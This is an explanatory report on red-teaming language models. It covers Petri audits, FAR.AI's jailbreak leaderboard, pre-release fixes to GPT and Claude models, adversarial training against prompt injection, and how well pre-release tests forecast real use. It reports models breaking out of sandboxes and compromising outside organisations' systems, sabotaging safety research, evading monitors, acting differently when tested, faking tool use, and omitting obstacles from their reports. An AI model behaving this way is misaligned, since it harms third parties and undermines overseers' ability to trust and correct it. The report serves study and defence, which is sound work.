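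Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because they depend on the mixture of seeds. If a model deceives users in half of the situations that tempt it to, and 20 of 200 seeds contain such a temptation, it will deceive users in 5% of conversations. With 40 such seeds, the same model would deceive users in 10%. Petri also doesn't search for the worst case as a jailbreak program does, since each auditor tried each seed only once.

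Another difficulty is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Version 2.0 added a program that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. Anthropic's researchers also rewrote many seeds to make them more realistic. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested fell by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the checker alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone. Some clues have to stay because, for example, testing how a model handles unusual power requires giving it that power.

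In May 2026, Anthropic announced Petri 3.0, which separates the auditor from the target so that users can change one without the other. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software that a real coding agent uses, with that agent's instructions and tools. According to Meridian Labs, which built Dish with the UK AI Security Institute's red team, this means the auditor has less to invent and there are fewer signs that the target is being tested. Petri 3.0 also connects to Bloom, a tool that examines a single behaviour in more depth.

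Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that no AI company controls it.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

FAR.AI's leaderboard uses random combinations of jailbreak techniques. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques for it, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request. The rest support or disguise it, for example with a false claim of authority, an encoding or a scripted follow-up message. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations.

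The researchers had a program draw 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly. The targets were the leading models of four companies in July 2026: Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 360 harmful requests were split evenly across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that two outside specialists had each reviewed, and the other half were less technical but openly harmful. An answer counted as a success only if automated judges found that it complied, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

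Trying every combination on every request would have taken more than two million attempts, so Timm and colleagues tested the combinations in three stages. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. The researchers tried those that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the domain, and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of them (75%). They also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak.

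| Model | Plain requests answered at least once, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol look equally safe on the plain requests. The random search revealed a large difference between them without any expert choosing the attacks. This is some of the clearest evidence that automated red teaming can help a buyer choose between models that a benchmark of direct requests can't tell apart.

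The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but the random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

Biology was the best-protected domain. The random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models, and each company's service blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests before the model could answer. Google's service blocked almost nothing in the other four domains, where Gemini was weak. This suggests that filters account for much of the protection in biology. Other defences also work, because OpenAI's service blocked few plain requests about explosives and the search still found no universal jailbreak there.

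Anthropic's service blocked every plain request in all five domains. All of these requests were harmful, so the result doesn't show whether the service would also block a chemist's legitimate question.

### How FAR.AI calculates the cost of a jailbreak

The average cost is the total spent attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Grok 4.5's 63 jailbreaks averaged $58 each, which implies a total of about $3,650. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 18 jailbreaks had a higher average cost, which implies a total of about $5,000. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the expected cost of finding the first. They multiply the price of an attempt by the number of attempts per combination and by the number of combinations an attacker would have to try.

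They assume that the attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. Otherwise, the attacker continues to 103 requests in total, which gives an 80% chance of recognising a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and a 5% risk of accepting one that works 75% of the time. If a share s of the combinations passes the first check, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 95s attempts per combination. If one in ten passes, that is 17.5 attempts, compared with 103 without the first check.

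The number of combinations to try depends on how common universal jailbreaks are. The researchers raise this number if the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks. Outside biology, the expected cost of the first jailbreak ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Changing the assumptions affected these figures considerably but never changed the order of the models.

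*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a much lower figure of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, where the expected cost of the first jailbreak is $206. The $24 appears to be an average over all the jailbreaks found there. The announcement also describes $58 as the price of an attack that works in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this, because it counts any attack that is universal in at least one domain and reports no universal attack on Grok 4.5 in biology.

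When a search finds no working combination, the formula would divide by zero, so Timm and colleagues use the rule of three, the same approximation that sets an upper limit on a harm rate when a test finds no harm. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations do. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 combinations on average, which the researchers estimate would cost at least $14,200.

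Even a rate just under 0.3% would mean about 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. The $14,200 is also an average, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance of finding a jailbreak within the first 100 combinations is about 26%. Finally, the $14,200 figure is the same for all 12 pairs of model and domain in which the search found nothing, including biology for the two weaker models, so it can't help a buyer choose between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

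### The leaderboard's limits and the Minimal Standard

The automated judges probably missed some jailbreaks. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the judges had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the misses are spread evenly, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. None of the 200 hand-labelled answers from earlier Claude and GPT models was a successful attack in the final labels, so the miss rate for those companies' models is unknown. The zeros are therefore less certain, but the large gap between the two pairs of models still holds. The staff also didn't check whether the harmful instructions would work in practice.

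A more serious limit is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, the kind most likely to succeed against the two strongest models. A buyer should consider GPT-5.6 Sol's result of zero alongside the universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found before launch.

FAR.AI also tests models for developers, which gives it a possible conflict of interest. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes its work with OpenAI on testing GPT-5 and improving its safeguards. FAR.AI might want to please a partner, and a company that has worked with it may have had a chance to prepare for the kinds of attack it uses. There is no sign that these ties decided the ranking, and Claude Fable 5 did equally well, but a second ranking from an independent group would be reassuring.

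Timm and colleagues published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with their results. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of these static attacks reliably gets the model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that other developers already use, such as filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. FAR.AI says that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure.

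That makes the standard more useful for ruling models out than for choosing among those that pass. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. The July figures don't cover newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

### People and programs on the same task

FAR.AI's expert had a much higher success rate than the random search. Of the expert's 500 combinations, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. The expert did better mostly by choosing techniques with a good record and leaving out those that add little. More of the expert's jailbreaks also worked in three or more domains.

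The expert and the random search found the same weak spots. Timm and colleagues compared success rates across the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.93. They conclude that expertise made the attacks more effective without revealing different kinds of vulnerability. But the expert had to use the same 67 techniques as the program and couldn't revise an attack after seeing a reply, so even a brilliant red-teamer had little chance of finding a new kind of weakness. The comparison does show that a developer can use an inexpensive random search to decide where to send its experts.

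*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), from the security company Dreadnode, compares people who worked on a set of challenges by hand with people who used programs on the same set. Each result covers one person's work on one challenge.

| Approach | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Manual | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 69.5% |
| Automation combined with manual work | 63.1% |
| Automation only | 76.9% |

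Only 3% to 5% of users automated anything, and they chose to do so. They may have been more skilled than the rest or picked challenges that suit a program. The lower rate for mixed approaches also doesn't prove that human involvement hurts, because people may switch methods when a challenge is hard. A fairer test would assign people to a method at random.

Wei and colleagues gave their program and experts working manually the same number of queries, and the program found 47 confirmed failures while the experts found 12. The result is impressive because programs usually get many more tries than people. However, it comes from one model, and the program's designers wrote the scoring scheme.

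Such comparisons are hard to make fairly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that skill varies widely in open competitions, as it did in Gray Swan's, so the average competitor's results understate how effective human red teaming can be. A program may also make thousands of attempts in the time a person makes one, and so find more failures per hour despite a lower success rate per attempt. For a developer with a fixed budget, the number of distinct failures found per dollar or per day would be a better measure.

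Instructions may also affect what red teaming finds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions that earlier projects gave to attacker models with those they gave to people. In one example, the developers told the attacker model to act as a skilled red-teaming engineer and gave it principles and examples to follow. If human testers get looser instructions, that may partly explain a difference between what they find and what the model finds.

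Programs are best at thoroughness. No person would try 1,000 combinations in five domains on four models, or repeat them all after each update. But people had already published or shared online most of the techniques in FAR.AI's program, and a program that only recombines existing techniques can't add new ones. People can also notice failures that a judge isn't designed to detect. For example, a judge that scored only the harmfulness of the words would have missed GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices.

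People are also needed to interpret scores. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, which looked like better behaviour. Researchers who read the conversations found that the opportunities to misbehave had become subtler and that some models had probably failed to notice them.

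## How developers use the findings in training and release decisions

A red team, human or automated, gives a developer the prompts it used and the bad replies they produced. The developer must then confirm each failure, decide how much it matters, find its cause and choose a remedy. Remedies can change the model, the filters around it or who may use it.

### One finding, from report to regression test

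Suppose a tester reports that a certain role-play gets a model to help with fraud. An engineer first tries to reproduce the failure. Because a model's answers vary, a single refusal doesn't prove the tester wrong. If the attack works one time in ten, the engineer needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it again. The engineer should also record how often the attack works, as a baseline for measuring later improvement.

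The severity rating determines how urgently the developer acts, and it can be a matter of opinion. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Another company might have rated it higher, because a sandbox exists to prevent such access. Counts of "low-severity" findings are therefore hard to compare between developers.

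The same bad answer can have several causes. The model may never have learned to refuse help with fraud, or it may refuse a plain request but comply when role-play disguises it. A filter may also be at fault, or the product instructions may encourage the model to stay in character. Engineers can separate these causes, and so narrow the choice of remedy, by repeating the attack with the filters off, with different instructions and without the role-play.

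| Remedy | What it changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More training | The model's own refusals | Takes time and can increase over-refusal |
| A new or retrained filter | What reaches the model or the user | May block harmless requests, and attackers may get around it |
| Changed instructions or product design | How one application uses the model | May not protect other applications that use the same model |
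| Limited access or a delayed release | Who can use the model, and when | Leaves the weakness in place and makes legitimate users wait |

Developers often start with the quickest fix. When Anthropic found child-safety weaknesses in the models it released in June 2026, it addressed them largely by updating the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, and left changes to training for later releases. A company that runs such a model with its own instructions may not have this protection and would need to check.

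Serious problems can call for several remedies. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested its safeguards against an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It concluded that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the incident. OpenAI still trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, added misuse protections and monitoring, and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

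After the fix, the engineer repeats the attack, preferably many times. If it used to work in 20% of attempts, there is an 11% chance that ten attempts would all fail even if the fix had done nothing. The engineer should also check for over-refusal and rerun the ordinary benchmarks. The developer then adds the attack to a regression test, a set of old failures tried on every new version in case any have come back.

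Regression tests are needed because newer models are sometimes less safe. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injection. A buyer who tested one version should repeat the tests before moving to the next.

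### How a finding becomes a benchmark

A single prompt from a red teamer is too little for a benchmark, so developers use it to generate many similar ones. Outside testers of DALL-E 3 found ways to make it produce sexual images, images of self-harm and images that could spread misinformation. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' in some of these areas.

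In the finished product, a language model turns the user's request into the prompt that DALL-E 3 receives. OpenAI used a classifier based on GPT-4 to check whether the language model refused each test request or rewrote it enough to comply with the policy. Because this test checked only the text, it might miss an innocent-looking prompt that still produces a sexual image. Testers had already used such prompts on an earlier DALL-E system.

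Developers can also use red teaming to design new evaluations. Testers discovered that GPT-4 could read and write Base64, a standard way to encode data as ordinary characters. This ability is harmless in itself, but a monitor that reads only plain text could miss an encoded message. OpenAI then developed evaluations of whether one model could encrypt or compress a text so that another could recover it. The people who tested GPT-4o's speech had many voices and accents, so OpenAI used their data to build tests of whether the model's abilities and refusals were consistent across speakers.

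Generated prompts add less evidence than the same number of independent prompts would. Suppose a developer turns 20 attacks into 1,000 prompts, 50 for each attack. If results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction counts them as about 170 independent prompts. The new benchmark is also static, so it can show whether a known weakness has returned but won't find new ones.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and a fix before release

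GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest recent case of a fix made before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of whether the model could help someone misuse biology. On 26 October 2026, 22 days before the public release, OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the same checkpoint with different safeguards. One had no biological safeguards, another kept its refusal training but had its biological filters switched off, and others had the full protection planned for the product.

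One of SecureBio's benchmarks tests whether a model acting as an agent will help evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Earlier pre-release models from OpenAI refused every request on it, even with their filters off, but the first unfiltered variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none.

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
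| Filters off, first version | 2.1% |
| Filters off, updated version | 100% |
| Full safeguards, three configurations | 100% |

Sometimes the first version replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and continued helping. SecureBio considers this safer than using the dangerous sequence, but a user could later apply the same method to the dangerous one.

SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated variants on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later. The filters would have protected ordinary users even without the fix, since every variant with full safeguards refused throughout. The fix matters if an attacker gets past the filters or OpenAI switches them off for a trusted customer.

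A fixed benchmark, rather than an open-ended search, revealed this problem. SecureBio had given the same test to earlier models, so it could use the benchmark as a regression test and see the change. A comparison of biological knowledge would have missed it. The first variant without filters scored about 61% on a difficult virology test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio excludes refused questions from that score.

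The retest is good evidence that OpenAI fixed this failure, but weaker evidence about other dangerous requests, because OpenAI already knew which task the model had failed. It is also unclear how OpenAI made the change. The updated variant had the same underlying checkpoint, so the company may have trained that checkpoint further or changed the model's instructions, and either change might work differently when someone rewords the request.

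OpenAI itself also saw both GPT-6.2 models become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted their refusals in response, according to the system card discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz says the adjustment only partly solved the problem. The card may be describing the weakness that SecureBio found, a different one, or both.

Other weaknesses remained at release. The two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors in some tests. OpenAI released both models with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. A system card can therefore disclose a problem that the developer has decided to accept, so buyers should check whether each finding comes with a fix.

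### One Claude model with two sets of safeguards

Feffer and Sinha found no developer that withheld a model because of red teaming. In April 2026, however, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity, and planned to use its findings to prepare safeguards for later models. This shows that test results can stop a general release, although Anthropic's stated reason was the large increase in the model's capabilities rather than a failure that a red team had found and the company couldn't fix.

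Anthropic has since found a way to release such models more widely. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone. Organisations that do beneficial work in these fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. The release decision therefore includes which safeguards apply to which users.

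Because Fable and Mythos are the same model under two sets of safeguards, comparing their scores also shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) discusses a benchmark table that Anthropic published with the 5.1 versions. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. Cyber safeguards caused the drop, although according to paddo the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Fable's score is therefore the relevant one for a buyer who will use Fable, since that buyer may not be able to get Mythos.

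The loss may come from how the filter works. In Fable 5, the filter passed requests that looked like cyber work to an older fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. This limits what an attacker can gain from the newer model, but attackers can still exploit the older model's weaknesses. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of version 5.1 happened on the fallback model. Developers who use this kind of filter therefore need to red-team the fallback model as well.

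Anthropic also updated the 5.1 filters to produce fewer false alarms and reported that testers had found no jailbreak of critical severity. Retesting is particularly important after such a change because a filter that blocks fewer harmless requests may also let more harmful ones through.

Outside testers can influence a model's safeguards before release only if they get access early enough. In earlier work with Anthropic, UK government researchers received models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute can still find problems after release, but the first customers will already have the model.

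The release of Mythos 5.2 shows that developers can still need to use a lot of judgement even when they have plenty of data. Anthropic had teams use the model on difficult scientific problems, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. In that exercise, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

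Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but objects that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have crossed the threshold. The objection is strong because if a developer doesn't set the limit before the test, readers can't know whether any plausible result would have changed the release.

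### Whether the findings choose between checkpoints

None of these cases shows a developer choosing one checkpoint over another because of red-team results. SecureBio tested a single checkpoint of GPT-6.2 Astra, and Fable and Mythos are the same model. In both cases, the differences were in the safeguards or in who could use the model. Developers may well compare checkpoints privately on such evidence, but these accounts don't show how much weight they give it.

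OpenAI has published results from a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could run the same simulation on two checkpoints and prefer the one with fewer flags, after checking that the difference came from better behaviour. A model that is harder to monitor could also receive fewer flags, and OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

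### Experiments in training against attacks

The most direct way to use red-team findings is adversarial training. The developer attacks a model, pairs each successful attack with the response the model should have given, trains on these pairs and attacks again. A good experiment tests the retrained model on attacks like those in the training data, on new kinds of attack and on ordinary tasks.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind used automated attacks to test and train Gemini. In the test scenario, an assistant reads material containing hidden instructions to send the user's private information to an attacker. The automated attackers kept revising these instructions based on Gemini's responses. The researchers then trained Gemini to ignore such instructions and continue with the user's task. This made Gemini 2.5 more resistant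 to these attacks without noticeably reducing its general ability, though some adaptive attacks still worked. Several other defences that had seemed effective against fixed attacks did much worse once the attackers could adapt to them.

In December 2025, OpenAI described similar work on the agent in its Atlas web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, which could test an attack in a simulator, see how the agent reasoned and acted, and improve the attack. In one example, a hidden instruction in an email led the agent to send the user's resignation to their boss when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found, and this version detected the instruction and warned the user. OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the training, so the size of the improvement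 is unknown.

*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) measured how much of the benefit carries over to unfamiliar attacks. The researchers took one example of each jailbreak strategy, had a language model write many variations, and trained a filter on them. The filter cut the success rate more than 240-fold for attacks similar to the examples and more than 15-fold for attacks that differed from them. If an attack had worked 60% of the time, reductions of exactly 240-fold and 15-fold would leave rates of 0.25% and 4%. Both are large improvements, but a developer who measured only the first would underestimate the remaining risk from unfamiliar attacks 16-fold.

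Training against attacks can also make a system refuse too much. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden requests. Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, but it blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and still stopped most attacks in automated tests. Members of the public then attacked a demonstration, and one found a universal jailbreak. The developers needed all three measurements because none alone would have shown whether the filter was both usable and secure.

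Improvements between two versions of a model are harder to attribute to any one change. The South Korean company SK Telecom released A.X K2 in August 2026. When the model answered without a reasoning stage, attacks succeeded on about 27 of 224 Korean prompts (12.1%). Attacks on its predecessor, A.X K1, succeeded on about 133 (59.4%), a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Red-team data may not have caused the improvement. The training overview in SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists safety as an aim of reinforcement learning, along with instruction following, human preferences and tool use, but does not mention red-team data. The company also changed the model's design and most of its training material. To measure the effect of adversarial training, it would need to train two versions of the model that differ only in whether their training data includes the attack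 data.

### Why the old test stops measuring robustness

Once a developer has trained on a red team's findings, repeating the same attacks no longer shows how well the model resists attacks in general. Suppose ten types of attack each work 40% of the time, and the developer trains on eight of them. Afterwards, those eight work 2% of the time and the other two work 30% of the time. The average over all ten is 7.6%, but an attacker with a new type of attack should expect a success rate closer to 30%.

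Training a model on red-team findings is the safety equivalent of benchmark contamination, except that it is deliberate and usually sensible. Simula explains that some system cards include a contamination disclosure, in which the developer admits that a model accidentally trained on its own test data. Readers need the same information about training on red-team findings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company's alignment evaluations relate to the model's training and what the results show about behaviour in new situations. Buyers should look for such an explanation before they use a safety score to predict how a model will behave.

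A test can stop being an independent check once a developer uses it to choose a checkpoint, even if none of its prompts enters the training data. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on 200 prompts each, and all have a true failure rate of 5%. If the errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will average about 2.4%, by luck alone. The developer should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again with new prompts before publishing a failure rate.

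The usual remedy is a held-out test, but holding back random prompts isn't enough. If a developer has 100 versions of one role-play, trains on 80 and tests on the other 20, the test mostly measures whether the model has learned to recognise that role-play. The developer should instead keep whole types of attack out of training. Even then the separation may be incomplete, because attacks that look different can exploit the same weakness, and the model's main training data may have included descriptions of a published attack.

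A held-out attack also loses much of its value once it reveals a failure, because the developer will want to fix the weakness and will then need another unseen attack for the next measurement. Keeping some attacks secret preserves the test for longer, but the developer can't responsibly ignore a serious failure just to protect a benchmark. An outside organisation can help by reporting the general weakness and withholding the exact prompts, although this may make the cause harder for engineers to identify.

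Fresh testers bring new ideas and have no attachment to the fix. They should know which defence they face and have time to adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

New testers may still repeat old attacks, and a model that recognises tests may behave well for them too. OpenAI found more signs of this test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, so a retest that finds no problems in the newer model is somewhat weaker evidence.

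### What laws and agreements require

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk", to evaluate them with up-to-date methods and reduce the risks they find. The evaluation must include documented adversarial tests. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate, so a provider can meet the testing duty even if some attacks on its model still succeed.

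Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. An audit doesn't have to include red teaming, since auditors can examine a company's records and procedures without attacking its models. Buyers who read the first audit reports should check whether the auditors did any red teaming.

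The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply.

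## What use after release shows about tests done before it

A developer can fix what testers found without learning whether the tests predict how a model will behave once people use it. There seems to be no public study that matches red-team findings from before a release with misuse, bug-bounty reports or incidents afterwards. Companies do publish accounts of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas such as fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Such cases show that a danger was real, but they include only the misuse the company caught, and they can't show how many of the testers' other findings ever mattered.

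### Forecasts checked against real conversations

The closest thing to a direct check is an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which compared forecasts made from tests before release with rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT afterwards. The researchers took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated judge checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After release, the same judge checked real conversations with the new model. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models.

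The researchers also made forecasts from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which come from real use and had made earlier models misbehave. A regression test built from red-team findings works in much the same way. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, forecasts from the challenging prompts were right about whether it rose or fell in 54% of cases, hardly better than chance. Forecasts from the simulated conversations were right in 92%. The sample is small, with at most 27 cases, because the comparison covers nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases.

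Hard prompts probably do badly here because most real conversations are nothing like them. A model can improve on the prompts its predecessor failed and still get slightly worse on millions of ordinary ones. The study didn't measure what a determined attacker could achieve, so it isn't evidence against using hard prompts to test that.

The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4, which the researchers fixed before looking at the results, were on average no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2.

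To find out why the forecasts were wrong, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on its own real conversations. Any difference from the live rate had to come from the test set-up rather than from a change in what users were asking. The set-up caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live product, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Other errors may go unnoticed, because a mistake the judge makes both before and after release won't show up as a bad forecast.

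The simulation will also miss most very rare failures, as any sample of ordinary prompts would, so developers still need people or programs to search for them.

Outsiders can try the same method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, so they are a weak guide for a buyer but better than guessing.

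### Tests that harmed real systems

In the summer of 2026, testing caused security incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. An assessment Anthropic published in September added a fourth incident. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. As is normal in tests of hacking ability, they ran without the cyber safeguards used in the released products.

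This can also happen without a wrong setting. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during an internal evaluation, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case at the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Testing dangerous abilities with the safeguards off is hazardous, so testers should confirm that the environment is sealed before they start instead of relying on what the prompt tells the model.

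The incidents also suggest that the tests before release were inadequate. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits did not lead it to expect misconduct this serious. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of being real with signs of being simulated.

Anthropic had also chosen between two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had trained on tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its way. The version without those tasks did slightly worse in the alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended. Anthropic released it anyway, because the gap was within the usual variation between training runs and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake, so the evaluations had favored the right version, but by too little to outweigh the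 difference in usability.

### When a model misjudges whether it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's inference that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and classified it as a test or not. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

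| Source of the conversation | Separate copy calls it a test | Metagaming | Model states that it is in an alignment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% | 0.018% |
| Simulated use | Within 2.6 times real use | Within 2.6 times real use | Within 2.6 times real use |
| Ability tests | At least 98.9% | At least 0.84% | None found |
| Alignment tests | At least 98.9% | 62% to 76% | 1.2% to 26.8% |

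Nearly every conventional test is recognisable as a test, often from its format alone, such as an exam-style question, but that doesn't mean the model was thinking about it at the time. Awareness in a model's own reasoning is by far the most common in alignment tests, which tempt a model to scheme or cheat, and it was more likely to affect the model's decisions there than in simulated use. Awareness should distort ability tests less, because knowing that a mathematics problem is an exam question doesn't help to solve it, though a model could still underperform on purpose. The study included no jailbreak tests, so it doesn't show how much awareness distorts those. GPT-5.2 is also several versions old, and OpenAI has since reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

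Tests of agents are harder to disguise because the tools have to respond believably. OpenAI's researchers had one model simulate the tools' responses and asked another to tell the simulated run from the real one. The simulated run passed as real 11.6% of the time. When the first model could consult the original conversation, the code and records of earlier tool use, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the second model were guessing.

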